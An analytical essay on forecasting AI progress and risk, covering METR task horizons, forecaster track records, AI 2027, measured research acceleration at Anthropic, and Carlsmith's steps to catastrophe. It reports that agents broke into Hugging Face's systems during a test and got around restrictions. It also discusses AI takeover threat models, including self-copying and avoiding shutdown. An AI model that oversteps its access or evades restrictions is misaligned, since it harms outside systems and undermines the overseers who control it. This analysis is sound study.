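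Naam makes a strong case against treating test results as a description of office work. Hong (2026) supports it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She tried six models on tasks from her own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for staff. Naam's claim about the slower trend is less secure because it covers only four months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the progress.

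### How forecasters of AI have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about dangers to humanity, along with nearer-term events that would test their judgement. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

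| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Together, the four outcomes probably favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes are independent. They are far from independent, since one surprise about the pace of language models could explain all four.

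The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technologies that then progressed less than either group forecast. The experts forecast a 2024 price of $3.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more of technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending the current trend.

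The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates. The superforecasters' misses on AI are therefore a good reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but only a weak reason to prefer the experts' view of the danger.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative but warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy.

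### AI 2027 and the spread of dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI that programs better than any person speeds up AI research in early 2027, and superintelligent AI follows by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the events that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

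Later evidence is mixed. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that METR has found that research speed at Anthropic has doubled, which the scenario did not forecast until early 2027. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those at OpenAI and Google. His comparison is a little harsh, because the scenario used METR-style lengths and its authors knew that real work might differ. Research speed is closer to what their argument depends on, but METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end progress is not ahead of the scenario's schedule.

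Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive now range from months to generations. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that Ryan Greenblatt treats METR's finding as strong evidence that it will come within one or two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AI with general human ability exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

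Much of this spread comes from how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend, and it suggests that many of the researchers had no settled date in mind.

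As with fusion, the measured trend covers only part of what has to happen for a forecast of human-level AI to come true. Besides rising test scores, the date depends on at least three things. AI has to become good at work that can't be graded automatically, companies have to keep paying for larger systems, and people have to agree on what counts as human level. If each independently has a 70% chance of happening by a given year, the chance that all three happen by then is about 34%.

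### AI that speeds up AI research

The short dates rely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for signs of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but calls that share very uncertain.

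Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a large gain for individuals is compatible with a modest one for the company. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest has to wait its turn at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does half the work 12 times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.85 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that speed-up above 2 without taking over more kinds of work. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work 12 times faster, the overall speed-up would be 5.7.

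Whether the process then keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose each doubling of ability needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before but makes research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes four months, any number of doublings could happen within 16 months, unless something else limits progress. If each doubling makes research only 1.3 times faster, each takes about 15% longer than the last, and growth slows. The threshold between these cases is like a multiplication factor of 1 in a nuclear reactor, but no published measurement shows which side of it AI research is on.

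METR's finding has drawn good objections. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which probably brought a one-off jump. He estimates a speed-up of 1.4 after allowing for that. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's in-house version of a general index of AI ability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the leading models since late 2024.

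Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removals, which Anthropic justified by saying that the details could help other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some grounds for doing so. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

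AI is very probably speeding up AI research, though perhaps only modestly. People still supply most of the important ideas, as OpenAI's researchers said of their recent models, although a specialist in the first stage of training credited an agent with suggesting important ones. METR saw nothing that would strongly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind several times during the visit.

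### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that what slows AI's effects on society lies outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and with people still in charge. Better methods first have to become useful products, and then people have to learn to use them and firms have to reorganise around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they rebuilt their factories to suit the motors.

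Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, because customers, insurers and regulators demand proof that a system is safe. They think an AI system becomes dangerous through the power people give it, and that people will not give it much until it has proved reliable in less important work. They would rather strengthen defences, such as computer security, than restrict who can build AI.

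This argument improves on Ehrlich's forecasts and the most alarming epidemic projections by taking account of how people respond. But it holds only if adoption is slow, people put caution ahead of competition, and control keeps working as systems improve.

The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI companies face almost no lag in adopting their own systems. Researchers at OpenAI need no regulator's approval to use a new agent, and in October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices. If AI research speeds up there, the systems could become very powerful before most other firms have reorganised. Adoption also looks fast outside AI companies. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold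 early in 2026. But revenue can grow that fast from a small base while most workplaces barely change, so this growth doesn't refute the comparison.

In a joint statement in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches strong general ability, and that a system with such ability would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree about how soon such a system will arrive.

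### Power, chips and pauses

Computing power is the easiest limit on AI to measure. In 2024 Epoch estimated that supplies of electricity and chips would allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they would reach that size less than seven years after GPT-4, around 2029. The limit therefore matters much more to a forecast for 2035 than to one for next year.

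People have also begun to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around its restrictions. Documented safety work by OpenAI's staff grew by 77% from January to September, and it grew faster after the July incident than before.

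These responses support the skeptics' expectation that people adapt once they see harm, but so far they have been small compared with the growth. Two weeks is little more than a tenth of a four-month doubling time, and by late November OpenAI's researchers were describing how they had developed a newer model. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace shortly before METR found his company moving about twice as fast as before. Lawmakers have done less than the companies. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* mentions demands that Congress at least see METR's full report. Either measure would help people notice an acceleration but wouldn't slow it.

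### From capable AI to catastrophe

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | Test scores and research data |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Spending and revenue |
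| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | Experiments, but no agreed measure |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | Small unauthorised actions |
| Such systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% | None |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

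The measured trends are mostly relevant to the first two steps, and skeptics and proponents disagree most about the next three. If each of those three had a probability of 10%, the overall probability would be 0.05%, compared with 25% if each had a probability of 80%. That difference comes entirely from three probabilities nobody has measured, and it is wider than the gap between the skeptical and concerned groups in the institute's 2023 project.

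Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objects to multiplying probabilities in this way. He argues that people tend to set the probabilities of later steps too low because they forget how different the world would be if the earlier steps had happened. He also thinks AI could cause disaster by many routes, so multiplying the steps of one route leaves out the others. Both points are fair, and they also apply to famine forecasts. Ehrlich could have said that war, disease or crop failure would each have been enough to cause disaster.

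The unauthorised actions of 2026 are relevant to the fourth step. They show that agents working on an assigned goal sometimes break rules and enter systems without permission, both inside and outside the laboratory. They do not show agents pursuing long-term plans of their own or holding on to power once people try to stop them. If such incidents are twice as likely when AI is heading for catastrophe as when it is not, a skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance should move to 0.24%, and a proponent at 20% should move to 33%. A skeptic could reply that early, visible failures give people time to adapt, and might put the ratio closer to 1.

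### Whether the probabilities are any use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar cases, as an insurer does, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Neither exists for AI extinction, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Nobody can check that judgement for very rare events, because a good record on ordinary questions reveals little about whether "1%" should have been "0.01%". By the rule of three, it would take about 300 forecasts of 1%, with none of the events happening, to conclude that 1% was too high. The institute found no link between short-term accuracy and views on extinction, which supports their argument.

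Proponents reply that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate the probability. Under the rule for precautions, p × s × L > C, a government that does nothing about a catastrophe is acting as though p were low or precautions were useless. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by recommending measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as better computer security and more openness from AI companies. This approach works well for cheap measures but doesn't help a government decide on a long halt to training, where the two groups' estimates still lead to opposite decisions.

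### The collaboration between skeptics and proponents

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 project to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so much. In April and May, the 22 participants read background material, exchanged arguments and looked for *cruxes*. A crux was a question that would be settled by 2030 and whose answer would change their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

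| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The groups barely moved towards each other. Ethical Psychology quotes a Vox article on the project, which concluded that missing information and lack of exposure to opposing views cannot explain the disagreement, because two months of information and opposing views changed so little. That seems right for these participants, but the institute chose them because they disagreed, and people with less settled views might have moved further.

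One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to such a question would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Even an answer that multiplied a skeptic's estimate by eight would raise it only to about 1%.

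Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The skeptics expected slower progress, thought people would notice problems and deal with them, and doubted that AI would have both the means and the motive to kill everyone. In effect, they started from a base rate, treating extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, while the concerned group started from a mechanism and thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

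The skeptics and the concerned group nearly agreed about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the same period, including a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their dispute about this century was therefore over how quickly severe harm could come and whether it would go as far as extinction.
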